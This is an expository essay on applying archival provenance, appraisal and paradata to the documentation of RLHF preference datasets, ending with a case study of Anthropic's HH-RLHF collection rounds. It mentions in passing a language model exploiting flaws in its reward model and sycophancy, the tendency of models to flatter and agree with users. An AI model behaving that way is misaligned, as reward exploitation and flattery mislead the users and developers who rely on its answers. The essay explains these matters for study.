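# Archival provenance and appraisal as methods for documenting human preference datasets

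## Preference data and archival principles

A human preference dataset is a collection of people's judgements about which of a language model's answers they prefer. Developers use these datasets in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a set of training methods that became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. The judgements influence how long and how cautious a model's answers are, and which of several true replies a user gets.

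Archival science is the study and practice of keeping records so that later readers can rely on them as evidence of what people and organisations did. European state archives worked out its main rules in the nineteenth century. The rule of provenance links every record to the body that made it and the work that produced it. Appraisal, a later and more contested practice, deals with which records to keep and why.

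Developers collect preference data in rounds, filter it, merge it with other data and pass on copies. The resulting file may hold many thousands of labels with almost no record of where they came from. Someone who did not make the dataset may still want to audit it, which here means checking who labelled what, when, under which instructions, and what the makers removed. Whether archivists' methods would make such an audit possible depends a good deal on how the data is produced.

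### From two answers to a trained model

A developer starts with a language model that has already learned to continue text and, usually, to follow simple requests. Someone writes a prompt, and the model (or two models) writes two answers. An annotator, who may be a paid worker, a volunteer or a user of a product, reads both and marks the better one. The prompt, the two answers and the label form a preference pair.

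Developers ask for comparisons because nobody can write down human preferences as a formula. They also do so because, as Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as the textbook, gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. The prompt asked for the name of the South African president. One model replied only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

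It is hard to know from this label whether the annotator rewarded the correct name, the warning, or simply the fuller reply. The correct name also depends on the date, since Zuma left office in February 2018. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong.

Some of what the annotator expressed may also be lost before training. Many interfaces ask how strongly the annotator prefers one answer. Some early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, which does not allow ties, and the developers then reduced each rating to a choice between the two answers.

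The pairs usually go to a reward model, which learns from them to score answers and then helps to train another model. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

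Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a score of 2 and the Zuma answer a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that an annotator will prefer the Ramaphosa answer with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. It is about 0.31 if the annotator chose the Ramaphosa answer and about 1.31 if the annotator chose the Zuma answer. The training algorithm adjusts the reward model to minimize the average penalty over all the pairs.

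Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. A single score therefore means nothing by itself, and nobody can use a reward model to recover what the annotators thought of an answer in isolation.

Once the reward model is ready, the developer has the language model answer many prompts, uses the reward model to score the answers, and adjusts the language model towards higher scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the language model may drift into answers that exploit flaws in the reward model and that nobody likes.

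Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, does without the separate reward model. Its derivation begins from the same objective of high reward with a penalty for drift. For that objective one can write down the best possible model exactly: it gives each answer the probability that the starting model gave it, multiplied by $e^{r/\tau}$ and divided by a constant for that prompt, where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for $r$ expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities. When both answers respond to the same prompt the constant cancels, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

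$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training on the pairs now changes the language model directly, shifting probability from the rejected answers towards the chosen ones, relative to the starting model. An auditor has less to examine because there is no separate scoring model to probe, so the pairs are the main independent evidence of whose preferences the model was trained on.

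In their basic form, both methods treat all annotators as one person. Liu and colleagues describe a common fix, which multiplies the score difference by a number $\beta$ that represents each annotator's consistency. With a score difference of 1, an annotator with $\beta = 3$ picks the higher-scored answer about 95% of the time, while an annotator with $\beta = 0.2$ does so only about 55% of the time, close to chance. Estimating $\beta$ requires knowing which labels came from the same person. If the developer dropped the annotator identifiers before release, later analysts cannot estimate it from the released data.

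### Why labs collect in batches

A lab needs to collect new preference pairs over time because preferences can change and old pairs become less useful as the model changes.

Part of the reason is statistical. Under the Bradley-Terry model, how much a reward model can learn from a comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the annotator prefers the first answer, and also depends on how much the two answers differ in features the reward model can detect. The value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the annotator is equally likely to prefer either answer, but about 0.01, roughly a twenty-fifth as much, when there is a 99% chance that the annotator prefers one of them. Once a model has improved, comparing its answers with its predecessor's mostly produces predictable results, from which the reward model learns little.

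A comparison between two old answers may still be close, but it is less relevant because the reward model will have to score what the current model writes, and different models phrase things differently and tend to make different mistakes. Labs therefore prefer "on-policy" pairs, in which the answers come from the current model or a closely related one. Lambert cites research favouring such pairs over popular datasets that pool answers from many models, but also says that the need for them "is not well documented". Some of the support is indirect. The reports on early versions of Claude and on Meta's Llama 2 describe several successive stages of training on feedback, with 14 in the Llama 2 data collection.

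Preference labels arrive in batches, each collected in one period with one set of instructions, annotators and models. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset grew this way, week by week. For labs that buy from a vendor, Lambert describes a typical small contract as costing about half a million dollars, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The lab and vendor first agree on a detailed instruction document that covers many corner cases. They use the early weeks to narrow down the goals and method, and the lab expects to discard a larger share of those batches for poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. Vendors schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, so the people who label in week five may not be the same people who labelled in week one.

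An auditor who ignores the batches can badly misinterpret the labels. Suppose annotators chose the longer answer 65% of the time in the second week but only 50% in the fifth. The lab may have told them to stop rewarding padding, the vendor may have brought in new people, or the newer model may write two long answers to every prompt, so that length no longer separates them. Dates on the labels would show that something changed between the weeks, but if the instructions, workforce and model all changed on the same day, the auditor could not separate the causes by analysing the labels and would need a document recording what changed.

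Such documents are rarely published. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that vendors' default terms often forbid labs from publishing the data they buy. He also notes that outsiders cannot check whether a model's behaviour matches the specification that the annotators received.

### Records, provenance and order

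Archivists have long worked with large quantities of paper that other people produced for their own purposes. For example, a ministry of transport might have an office that inspects bridges. In March an engineer reports a cracked girder. A week later the head of the office sends the minister a memo recommending closure of the bridge, and the minister refuses. In June the bridge fails, and the office drafts a press statement. A clerk in the registry, which logs incoming and outgoing papers, has numbered each document and put it in the bridge's file as it came in.

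Each of these documents is a record, which Duranti defines in *Reliability and Authenticity* as a document made or received in the course of activity. The engineer wrote the report as part of the job of inspecting a bridge, not to inform historians, which is why it can serve as evidence of the inspection.

An archivist who takes over the ministry's papers might sort them by subject, filing the engineer's report under "steel", the memo under "public safety" and the refusal under the minister's name. Every document would survive, but a reader could no longer see the most important fact in the original file, that the minister already had the engineer's warning when refusing to close the bridge.

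Archives in the early nineteenth century arranged papers by theme. *Provenance*, an encyclopedia article by Tognoli and Guimarães, traces the move away from this practice chiefly from a French instruction of 1841, which told archivists to group all documents from the same body, establishment, family or individual into one fonds. In the example, the ministry's papers form a fonds, and the archivist must not mix them with those of the railway company that owned the bridge. The French rule still allowed arrangement by subject within a fonds. In 1881, the Prussian State Archives ordered their staff to keep each administrative unit's records separate and in the order in which the registry had put them. Archivists call this the original order and keep it because it is evidence of how the creator worked. A Dutch manual of 1898 combined the French and Prussian rules and spread them to most Western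 countries.

Archival provenance covers the people, organisation and activity that created a body of records, and the context they give those records. The InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, defines it as a set of relationships between records and those who created, accumulated, maintained or used them. Its terminology database also lists definitions from computing, where the word tends to have a narrower meaning. In data workflows, provenance is a record of dependencies, such as which table came from which other table and through what program. That chain of datasets and processing steps is better called lineage. The lineage of a scanned bridge report might run from paper file to microfilm to image. This would be useful, but it would not show why the office inspected bridges, or whether a junior engineer had the authority to recommend closing one.

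Within a fonds, a series is a group of records that the same activity produced and that the creator kept together, such as all the bridge inspection files. The series became important in a dispute over how to handle reorganisations. If bridge inspection moves from a ministry of works to a ministry of transport while a file is still in use, it is no longer clear whose fonds the file belongs to. In 1966 the Australian archivist Peter Scott proposed that archivists stop forcing such records into one creator's group, and instead treat the series as the main unit and link it to every body that contributed to it. Tognoli and Guimarães trace much recent thinking on provenance to this proposal, including the view that it was never realistic to assume one creator for each body of records. Preference data also have several creators. A lab writes the instructions, a vendor hires the people, the people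 choose, and one or more models write all the options they choose between.

The chain of custody documents who has held a body of records and what each holder did to it. For the bridge files, it might run from the registry to a basement store, where damp destroyed two boxes, and then to the national archives.

Archival description is the written account of all this. It starts with the fonds as a whole and works down through series and files to single items, so that facts about an entire series need to be written only once. A finding aid presents this description to readers. A good one would let a stranger learn that the bridge files exist, that they cover certain years, that two boxes are missing, and that the clerk's numbering is intact. Even readers with permission to enter an archive need a way to find out what it holds. The InterPARES dictionary from an earlier phase of the project makes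 access depend on both legal authorisation and the existence of finding aids.

### Reliable when made, authentic since

A reader of the engineer's report may worry that the engineer never visited the bridge and, separately, that someone altered the report afterwards.

Duranti distinguishes a record's reliability from its authenticity. Reliability is the record's ability to stand for the facts it is about. It depends on whether the record's form is complete, with a date and a signature for instance, and on how tightly rules governed its making. Authenticity means that the record is what it appears to be, and that nobody has manipulated, substituted or falsified it since its completion. Proving later that a record is authentic does not make it more reliable. For example, an official seal on a false report certifies only that the report is the original.

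Authenticity is now easy to establish for digital files, but reliability is not. With a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, a user can check whether even one character has changed since someone published the code, but not whether the annotators read the answers. Duranti anticipated this imbalance in the 1990s, when record-keepers were working on electronic seals and time stamps. She wrote that electronic records, as people then made them, "might be authentic, but they are certainly not reliable". She proposed controlling how people make records, with set forms, step-by-step procedures and named responsibility.

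A preference label can reliably record only that a certain person, on a certain day, read two answers under particular instructions and chose one. Other evidence could confirm the fact stated in a certificate of citizenship, but no outside evidence can confirm a preference, and two annotators who disagree may both be reporting honestly. Duranti's tests of reliability apply fairly well to the record of a choice. She asks whether somebody made the record under controlled circumstances as part of the regular work, soon after the event, and whether that person was competent and had a duty or a direct interest to be accurate. An annotator paid by the item has a duty to be accurate but an interest in being quick. To judge which had more influence, an auditor would need the instructions, the training, the time spent on each pair and any second opinions.

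Most copies are at best as reliable as their originals. But Duranti notes that in Roman towns, officials transcribed private agreements into public registers under a controlled procedure, which made the register copy more reliable than the original. Similarly, someone who checks a preference dataset's labels and republishes it could produce a more reliable version, provided the checking follows a documented procedure. Without that documentation, users can't tell whether a difference between the two versions is a careful correction or a mistake.

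### Jenkinson, Schellenberg and the problem of selection

The Society of American Archivists defines appraisal as identifying materials with enough value for an archive to take them in, and also as deciding how long an organisation should retain its records. For preference data, the useful sense combines both, so appraisal here means the documented decision about which records to keep, for how long and why. A lab that deletes a bad batch is making a selection, but this counts as appraisal only if the lab records what it deleted and why.

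The best-known dispute in the field, between Sir Hilary Jenkinson in Britain and Theodore Schellenberg in the United States, was over who should make such decisions. Tschan (2002), in *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal*, reports that Jenkinson called Schellenberg's ideas on selection "dangerous" and that Schellenberg dismissed Jenkinson as "an old fossil".

The people who wrote and filed the bridge papers did so for their own purposes, with no thought of future historians. Jenkinson thought this made the papers impartial, and so valuable as evidence. An archivist who keeps only the interesting files destroys that impartiality, because the surviving set then reflects the archivist's judgement as well as the ministry's business. Historians would choose no better, since their own research interests would guide them and nobody can foresee what later researchers will need.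 Jenkinson therefore wanted archivists to keep the records and, if papers had to go, the administrators who made them to discard them in the normal course of work. The administrators should keep enough for a successor to carry on if the whole staff were gone.

Jenkinson was less of a purist than this suggests. Tschan shows that he knew how much paper the First World War had produced, accepted that archivists sometimes selected records, and late in life conceded that selection for research was bound to come.

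Schellenberg worked with even larger quantities. Between 1930 and 1952 the United States government created seven times as many records as it had in all the years since 1776. It was impossible to keep them all, and he thought doing so would not have helped scholars, who could never have found their way through them. He wanted archivists to choose which records to keep, and he distinguished the kinds of value they should consider. Records have primary value for the office that made them and secondary value for everyone else. Secondary value can be evidential, when records show how an office was organised and how it worked, or informational, when they contain information about the people, places and conditions that the office dealt with. The bridge file has evidential value as a trace of how the ministry handled warnings, and informational value for an engineer who studies metal fatigue.

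In *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records*, Schellenberg (1956) justified evidential value on grounds of accountability. He argued that an accountable government should preserve some minimum of evidence of how it was organised and how it functioned, whether or not anyone had a use for it yet. In the chapter on *Informational Values*, he conceded that archives keep most of their records for the information they contain, not for what they show about government action. He did not claim that his standards were precise and described them as little more than general principles.

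Most practicing appraisal archivists have agreed with him on the practical point. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary quotes a passage describing "almost universal condemnation" of the idea that archivists should have no part in destroying records. Jenkinson's objections lasted longer than his remedy, however. In the 1970s, the American archivist Gerald Ham complained that selecting records by research interest made the archivist a weathervane for academic fashion, and his German colleague Hans Booms argued that it required clairvoyance.

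A lab that keeps only the preference pairs that improve its model is selecting by what Schellenberg called primary value, and the resulting dataset can be a poor guide to how the lab worked. A rejected first batch, produced by confused annotators using draft instructions that the lab later rewrote, is nearly useless for training. But it has high evidential value, because it shows which judgements the lab corrected and in what direction. If only the final set survives, an auditor sees annotators who agree with the instructions and cannot tell whether they agreed from the start or whether the lab removed those who did not.

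Jenkinson would have let the lab, as the creator of the records, throw the batch out, but only if it decided according to its practical business needs, without considering that it was producing a historical record. Tschan calls this condition somewhat troublesome. A ministry in 1922 could perhaps have met it, but a company that expects lawsuits, regulators and hostile researchers probably cannot, which weakens the case for leaving the whole decision to the lab. Jenkinson's doubt about foresight is harder to dismiss. Lambert counts sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, among the biases that often fall outside the criteria labs give their annotators. A lab that used those criteria to decide what to keep would have had no reason to save the evidence that someone looking for sycophancy now wants. This is a reason to keep more than seems useful at the time, or at least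 to record what the lab discarded.

### What an auditor would ask

Put to a preference dataset, the archival ideas come down to a set of fairly plain questions.

1. Who gave each label, and in what capacity? An auditor does not need names, but does need to know which labels came from the same person, and whether that person was a paid worker, a volunteer or a user of a product.
2. When did the annotator give it, and in which batch? Batches are the nearest thing that preference data have to an original order, and shuffling the rows destroys them.
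3. Under which version of the instructions, and in what interface, did the annotator choose? Superseded versions matter as much as the final one.
4. Which model wrote each answer, and at what stage of its training?
5. What did the annotator record that the published label leaves out, such as the strength of the preference, a tie or a comment?
6. What did the makers remove, by what rule and on whose decision, and does the removed material still exist anywhere?
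7. From which earlier datasets does each pair descend, who has held the data since, and what did each holder change?
8. Is the file in the auditor's hands the same one that trained the model in question?
9. Where are the answers to these questions written down, and can an outsider find and read them?

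## Proposals to treat training data as archives

Since at least 2020, researchers have proposed that AI developers learn from archivists. These researchers mostly had photographs and scraped web text in mind, so their advice needs some adaptation for a lab that pays people to compare answers.

### Jo and Gebru's five lessons

Developers often gather data in bulk from wherever it is easiest to get. Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, called this approach laissez-faire and put it at the opposite end of a scale from curatorial archives, whose staff decide in advance what to collect and reject what does not fit. They thought the right point on the scale depended on the project, but argued that some human intervention has to come before any statistical rebalancing, because a dataset taken wholesale carries over the biases of the society and the platform it came from.

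*Lessons from Archives* groups its recommendations under five headings, including inclusivity and consent. For inclusivity, it recommends that data collectors adopt mission statements, as archives do. The Schlesinger Library at Radcliffe exists to document women's lives and looks for material accordingly, whereas language researchers have often started from a convenient source such as Twitter. For consent, its model is Mukurtu, a system in which Indigenous communities upload their own material, describe it in their own words and decide who may see it. Most crowdsourcing projects instead give participants a fixed set of labels. Preference labelling is an extreme case, since an annotator who dislikes both answers for different reasons often still has to pick one.

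Jo and Gebru suggested addressing concerns about power through consortia like those that small libraries use to share costs and holdings, though they acknowledged complaints about bureaucracy and unequal influence among members. They wanted to address ethics and privacy by making data collection a full-time profession, with a code of conduct and an outside body that could expel people who broke the code.

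Their advice on transparency matters most for an audit. It draws on an interview in 2019 with archivists at the Hoover Archives in Stanford, which collects material on twentieth-century wars and revolutions. Appraisal there has four levels:

1. **Mission statement.** A committee settles which topics the archive exists to document.
2. **Collection development policy.** A committee turns the mission into rules about what to collect, what to refuse and where to search.
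3. **Appraisal.** Curators judge whether a particular body of sources fits the mission, how rare it is, whether its provenance is authentic and what value it may have for future generations.
4. **Processing.** Staff work through folders or single documents, index them and update the finding aid. They may discard items that are private or irrelevant.

Archivists record their decisions as well as the contents of a collection. Jo and Gebru advised dataset makers to also keep "process records" of what they add and remove, and to have several people supervise the work at different levels. They described such practices as unheard of in machine learning.

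A lab that buys preference data already makes decisions at all four levels. It chooses which behaviours it wants judged, writes instructions and hires a vendor, accepts or rejects each week's batch, and deletes individual pairs. Suppose it rejects the first batch because the annotators misread the instructions, and later deletes 300 pairs that contain phone numbers. The finished file would lack those rows and have no record of why they were removed. A process record could be as short as two dated entries with reasons and names, and an auditor could use it to identify which deletions might have changed the preferences in the data.

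Jo and Gebru applied their advice to WebText, the dataset OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2. WebText held 8 million documents that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes. Jo and Gebru drafted a mission statement for the dataset that described how little anyone had intervened in the selection. They also outlined a companion dataset of English from Americans who seldom write online, which staff would gather through oral histories and kits sent to rural communities. They pointed out that OpenAI had not said which parts of Reddit it used or when it collected the links.

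This example resembles preference data because an upvote is a crude preference label. OpenAI selected the model's training text using the votes of unknown people, who had cast them for reasons unrelated to training a model. Jo and Gebru thought the filter could be seen as arbitrary, citing research on bots and spurious votes. Anyone checking those votes would have needed to know who cast them, when, and what the voters saw.

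### Filters as appraisal

In *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024) compare WebText with three later datasets. Pretraining data is the large body of text that a model learns to continue before anyone collects preferences. Desai and colleagues regard these datasets as informal archives because their makers gather varied material into a stable, named collection that other people then use to produce knowledge. The datasets are so large that their makers leave most of the selection to algorithms. Desai and colleagues argue that this filtering is a form of appraisal, since somebody had to decide what was worth keeping, though engineers tend to see it as a technical matter.

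The makers of C4, a widely used web dataset, excluded every document that contained any word from a list of "bad words". Later researchers found that the filter did not work well against harmful language and removed a disproportionate amount of text that mentioned sexual minorities or was in African American English.

The comparison of the four datasets shows how much such decisions vary:

| | WebText | The Pile | ROOTS | Dolma |
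|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | OpenAI | Volunteers, later the non-profit EleutherAI | BigScience, a workshop of over 1,000 researchers | Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit |
| Size and language | 0.04 terabytes, English | 0.8 terabytes, English | 1.6 terabytes, 59 languages | 5.4 terabytes, English |
| Test of quality | Reddit votes | Standard tool for web pages, no filter for other sources | Rules against repetition, page code and search-engine spam | Rules, some from earlier datasets |
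| Toxic language | Block list | Mostly documented, not removed | Removed documents with many flagged terms | Separate filters for each source |
| Privacy | No public account | Stressed that all the data was public | Removed duplicates, email addresses and other identifiers | Removed duplicates and identifiers, invites removal requests |
| Help for outsiders | List of the most frequent web domains | Notes on each source, some code | Account of decisions, search tool | Account of decisions, code, exploration tool |

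Dolma, the largest of the four datasets, is among the best documented, while WebText, by far the smallest, has the least documentation. Scale alone is therefore a weak excuse for poor records. But four datasets are a small sample, and the two best-documented ones came from a non-profit institute and a research collaboration, neither of which had a product to protect.

Early decisions about what to include in a dataset are hard to undo once others copy it. OpenAI never released WebText, but others rebuilt it as OpenWebText, which became part of The Pile. The Pile was taken offline after a copyright complaint about some of the books in it, but people still use it. To find out why a given page is in The Pile, a researcher may have to trace it back to a vote on Reddit.

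Desai and colleagues recommend that dataset makers document how and why they chose and excluded material, even when they cannot share the data itself. This suits preference data because vendor contracts often forbid labs to publish the pairs. Such a lab might still be able to list the batches it rejected and explain why.

Appraisal, however, fits preference data less well than pretraining data. The maker of a pretraining dataset selects from pages that already exist, whereas a lab commissions its preference pairs. Much of what shapes those pairs happens before there is anything to filter, when the lab writes the instructions, chooses the annotators and decides which two answers to show, and records that began with filtering would miss these decisions.

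Preference data fits archival ideas better than pretraining data does in one respect. A lab and its contractors make preference pairs in the course of their own work, which is very nearly how Duranti defines a record. A recipe in C4, by contrast, came from somebody's cooking website and was unrelated to the work of the people who collected it.

### Provenance and the people who label

Emily Maemura, who studies archived web data at the University of Illinois, objects that lessons from archives should start with archival provenance, the principle on which archivists base most of their work. To show what AI researchers mean by "provenance", she mainly uses a 2024 paper from the Data Provenance Initiative, which audits the sources and licences of training datasets.

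Maemura finds that the paper mostly reduces provenance to tracing data to its source and verifying that it is authentic. The creators it considers are chiefly writers and artists with rights to protect, and it classes the institutions that assemble datasets separately as "dataset creators". It mentions annotators only in passing. Maemura thinks the threat of lawsuits and regulation explains much of this emphasis.

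Archivists used to define the creator narrowly too. She cites the archivist Tom Nesmith's study of a journal that the fur trader Johann Steinbruck wrote on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. A traditional description would name Steinbruck and perhaps his employer, the North West Company. Nesmith also counted as provenance what made the journal possible or allows people to read it today: the Aboriginal practice of writing on birchbark, Steinbruck's marriage to an Aboriginal woman, the family that preserved the journal, and the editors who helped turn it into a coffee-table book in 1999.

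Maemura offers three lessons of her own:

- Evidence is always partial and political. She borrows the South African archivist Verne Harris's image of the archive as a sliver of what once existed, left over after officials destroyed some records and archivists selected from the rest.
- Concern for creators should go beyond licences and legal rights. Archivists have also come to consider their responsibilities to the people a record describes, to its users and to the wider community it affects.
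- A documentation standard cannot solve every problem of provenance. Somebody has to interpret the data and keep doing so, and she suggests that "data archivists" could be trained and paid for this work.

On creators, she proposes that researchers study annotators as co-creators of AI data, including their identities, social positions and how they interpret what they see. In the PRISM example about South Africa's president, the label could not show why the annotator preferred GPT-4's reply. A researcher who treated the annotator as a co-creator would ask why, and might also learn that the lab had instructed annotators to reward warnings and so had helped shape the preference.

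Maemura's criticism rests on a close reading of one group's work, which is not enough to show how AI researchers in general think about provenance. The Data Provenance Initiative also has a reason to keep its scope narrow, since it is usually possible to find out who licensed a dataset but never possible to describe fully the society that produced it. An auditor of preference data would need a scope between the two, and could reasonably record only the circumstances that could plausibly have changed a label, such as the annotator's first language, rate of pay and training.

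### Paradata

If an annotator takes four seconds to choose between two 600-word answers, the timing shows that the annotator cannot have read both, even though the label looks like any other. Survey researchers call such by-products of data collection "paradata". The sociologist Mick Couper introduced the term in the late 1990s for the keystrokes, cursor movements and scrolling that a computer could log while people answered a questionnaire. In 2008 the US National Center for Health Statistics published a file of paradata alongside the main data from its 2006 health survey.

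*Positioning paradata* (Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh, 2023) traces the term "paradata" from surveys to digital reconstructions of historic sites, where it covers the decisions behind a reconstruction, and then to archives. It adopts the InterPARES definition, which includes the procedures and tools behind an information resource and the people who carried out the work. Some specialists think the term is unnecessary. One of them, Mark Mudge, called the line between paradata and ordinary metadata a "distinction without a difference", though he agreed that people should document their processes.

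Most of this work deals with archivists' own use of AI. If an archive uses a program to sort a minister's emails, later readers should be able to find out which program it used and what the program did. InterPARES Trust AI, the successor to InterPARES Trust, also aims to bring archival ideas to responsible AI more generally, but much of its effort goes into AI tools for records and archives. In *The responsible use of Artificial Intelligence in archives*, Feliciati and Duranti (2025) argue that archivists should record paradata, or information about how a tool is used, for as long as they use the tool, not only when they adopt it. The same advice would suit a lab that rewrites its annotation instructions halfway through a contract.

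Other writers address the documentation of AI work more directly. Cameron and colleagues quote questions from the archival scholar Jenny Bunn, including what records AI research teams create to document their process. Huvila, in *Documenting AI Use in Humanities Research*, argues that existing documentation frameworks tend to stress technical matters and overlook the human side. Cameron, Franks and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating accountability*, reviewed AI laws and guidance from five jurisdictions and found that the texts clearly imply a need to keep records, but that it was harder to identify which documents would be sufficient evidence.

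The original survey meaning of paradata may be the most useful one for preference labels, since an annotation interface is a kind of questionnaire. The interface could log how long each choice took, which answer appeared on the left, whether the annotator scrolled to the end and whether they changed their first choice. Such logs also come closer to Jenkinson's ideal of impartial records than the reports a lab writes for auditors. The lab writes with those readers in mind, while a vendor may keep a timing log only to catch careless workers.

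Logging can threaten annotators' privacy, however. Software can collect paradata without their knowledge, and Cameron and colleagues note that simple techniques can predict a person's age and gender from cursor movements with considerable accuracy. A lab could reduce the risk by publishing summaries for each batch and letting an auditor see the full logs under supervision.

### How close this comes to preference labels

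None of these proposals is mainly about preference labels. Jo and Gebru discuss crowdsourced labels in general, Desai and colleagues keep to pretraining text, and Maemura covers annotators in part of one lesson. In *Archives and AI*, Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues (2021) surveyed 53 works and found plenty of research on using AI for archival work. They described applying record-keeping principles to AI's own data as an emerging trend, with Jo and Gebru as a leading example. More such work has appeared since, but archival studies of preference data still seem very rare, if any exist.

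Some of the best evidence that labs need such records comes from outside archival research. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on behavioural science, which has long documented that people answer questions on which they have no real opinion, form preferences on the spot and understand the same question differently. They tested two feedback datasets and found that the inconsistencies were systematic and leaned in particular directions. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

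Removing those annotators might be a sensible way to reduce noise, but it might also remove people who read the question differently from everyone else or had trouble with it because it was difficult. These results come from ratings of harm, and the effect on choices between two answers could be larger or smaller. Still, a single filter changed the outcome for almost one prompt in five, and a user of the filtered dataset could not discover this without a record of the filter and some information about the people it removed.

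Ghafouri and colleagues also identify a limit on what archivists could contribute. They argue that developers should establish whether a response is a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. Perfect records of who clicked, when and under which instructions would make careless clicks easier to identify but would not turn them into preferences.

### Objections to the analogy

One objection to these proposals is that training data is collected to improve a model's performance, not to preserve memory as archives do. Jo and Gebru acknowledge this difference in their section on limits, noting that many machine learning projects are commercial, which encourages developers to concentrate on paying customers and keep their data private. They reply that authenticity, privacy and inclusivity should matter in machine learning too, but leave the analysis of business models to others.

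For an audit, a better reply is that hardly anyone who creates office records does so to preserve memory, including the engineer who reported the cracked girder. The ministry's papers became useful to outsiders because a separate institution took custody of them, with rules about what the ministry had to hand over. Preference data has no equivalent institution, and an AI company has no commercial reason to create one. The objection weakens the hope that labs will adopt archival practices voluntarily more than it weakens the case for the practices themselves.

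Expense and delay are more practical worries. Jo and Gebru concede that several levels of review add both, and that full-time staff and documentation would be expensive at the scale of machine learning. If a reviewer needed two minutes for each pair, rereading 100,000 pairs would take more than 3,300 hours. A committee that met monthly could review decisions only once or twice during a six-week contract.

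They answer that consortia could share the costs, and that large institutions had already begun to adopt documentation schemes such as datasheets, which are structured descriptions of datasets. Another way to save money may be to follow the Hoover process, in which committees handle only the mission and the collecting policy, and professional staff handle particular collections. A lab could have a committee approve the instructions and the rules for rejecting data, while one employee logged each week's decisions. Nobody would need to reread every pair, because most facts about provenance apply to a whole batch.

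Some archivists object to treating archives as data. Michelle Caswell (2023), in *Against Archival Collections as Data*, argues that turning records into data strips away the context that makes them evidence: who created them, why, where, how and when. She writes that archivists convey this context by telling stories, which do not fit into spreadsheets. She wants slower archives and concludes, "I'd take a story over a datapoint any day." Mordell, in *Critical Questions for Archives as (Big) Data*, finds the possibilities encouraging but asks what digital archives become when people reframe them as data.

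Caswell criticizes the conversion of archives into data, while Maemura explicitly proposes the reverse, reading data as archives. Caswell's argument supports Maemura's proposal insofar as both want more context, but it also exposes a difficulty. A letter in an archive existed before anyone made it a row in a table, and a reader can go back to it, whereas a preference label begins as a row in a table. If nobody recorded the annotator's reasons at the time, there is no fuller original to consult, and a data archivist can later note that the reasons are missing but cannot recover them.

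Jo and Gebru also accept that selective collecting gives archivists power over what survives and leaves them open to political pressure. They argue that dividing the work among several people at several levels spreads that power more widely than leaving it to a single engineer compiling a dataset. This is probably true inside a lab, but an outsider gains little if all of those people work for the company that trained the model. Jo and Gebru therefore also call for governance bodies within and across institutions to audit the collectors, and wrote in 2020 that the machine learning community had none of these safeguards.

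## Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset

In 2022 Anthropic published about 169,000 preference pairs under the name HH-RLHF, where HH stands for "helpful and harmless". *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) reported that other papers had cited the work more than 1,000 times and that developers had trained over 200 models on the data. The dataset is a good test case for the archival questions because Anthropic released the labels and also described how it collected them, though most of that description is in a paper and very little is in the files.

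### Three rounds of collection

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain that annotators chatted with a model through an interface that showed them two replies at each turn. The annotator picked one, and the conversation continued from there, so a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

Annotators worked on two tasks. In the helpfulness task, they asked the model for help with anything that could be done in text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the red teaming task, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the more harmful reply.

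The comparisons came in three rounds:

| Round | Helpfulness | Red teaming | Where the replies came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 44,000 | 42,000 | A model trained to imitate a helpful, honest and harmless assistant |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 | The best of several drafts (usually 16), as scored by an early reward model |
| Online | 22,000 | None | A succession of models trained on the labels so far, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks |

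The later rounds depended on the earlier ones. In the second round, a reward model trained on base-round labels picked the best draft, so the first annotators' preferences influenced which replies the second-round annotators compared. A provenance record that listed only the language model that wrote those replies would omit the first annotators.

Bai and colleagues collected more data after the base round because their reward models became unreliable at high scores, where there were few training examples. A reward model trained on all the data correctly predicted 74% of held-out choices from the base round, 70% from the rejection-sampling round and 67% from the online round. They took the decline as a sign that the replies were getting better and harder to tell apart.

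Bai and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained one model on about 44,000 base-round comparisons and another on about 15,000 from each round, using the same settings. Annotators clearly preferred the second model, so neither the amount of data nor the training settings could explain the gain. The experiment was possible only because the team had kept the data from each round separate. It could not show that newer models were the reason the later data was better, though, because the annotators had also changed. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this and think annotator quality probably improved during the project.

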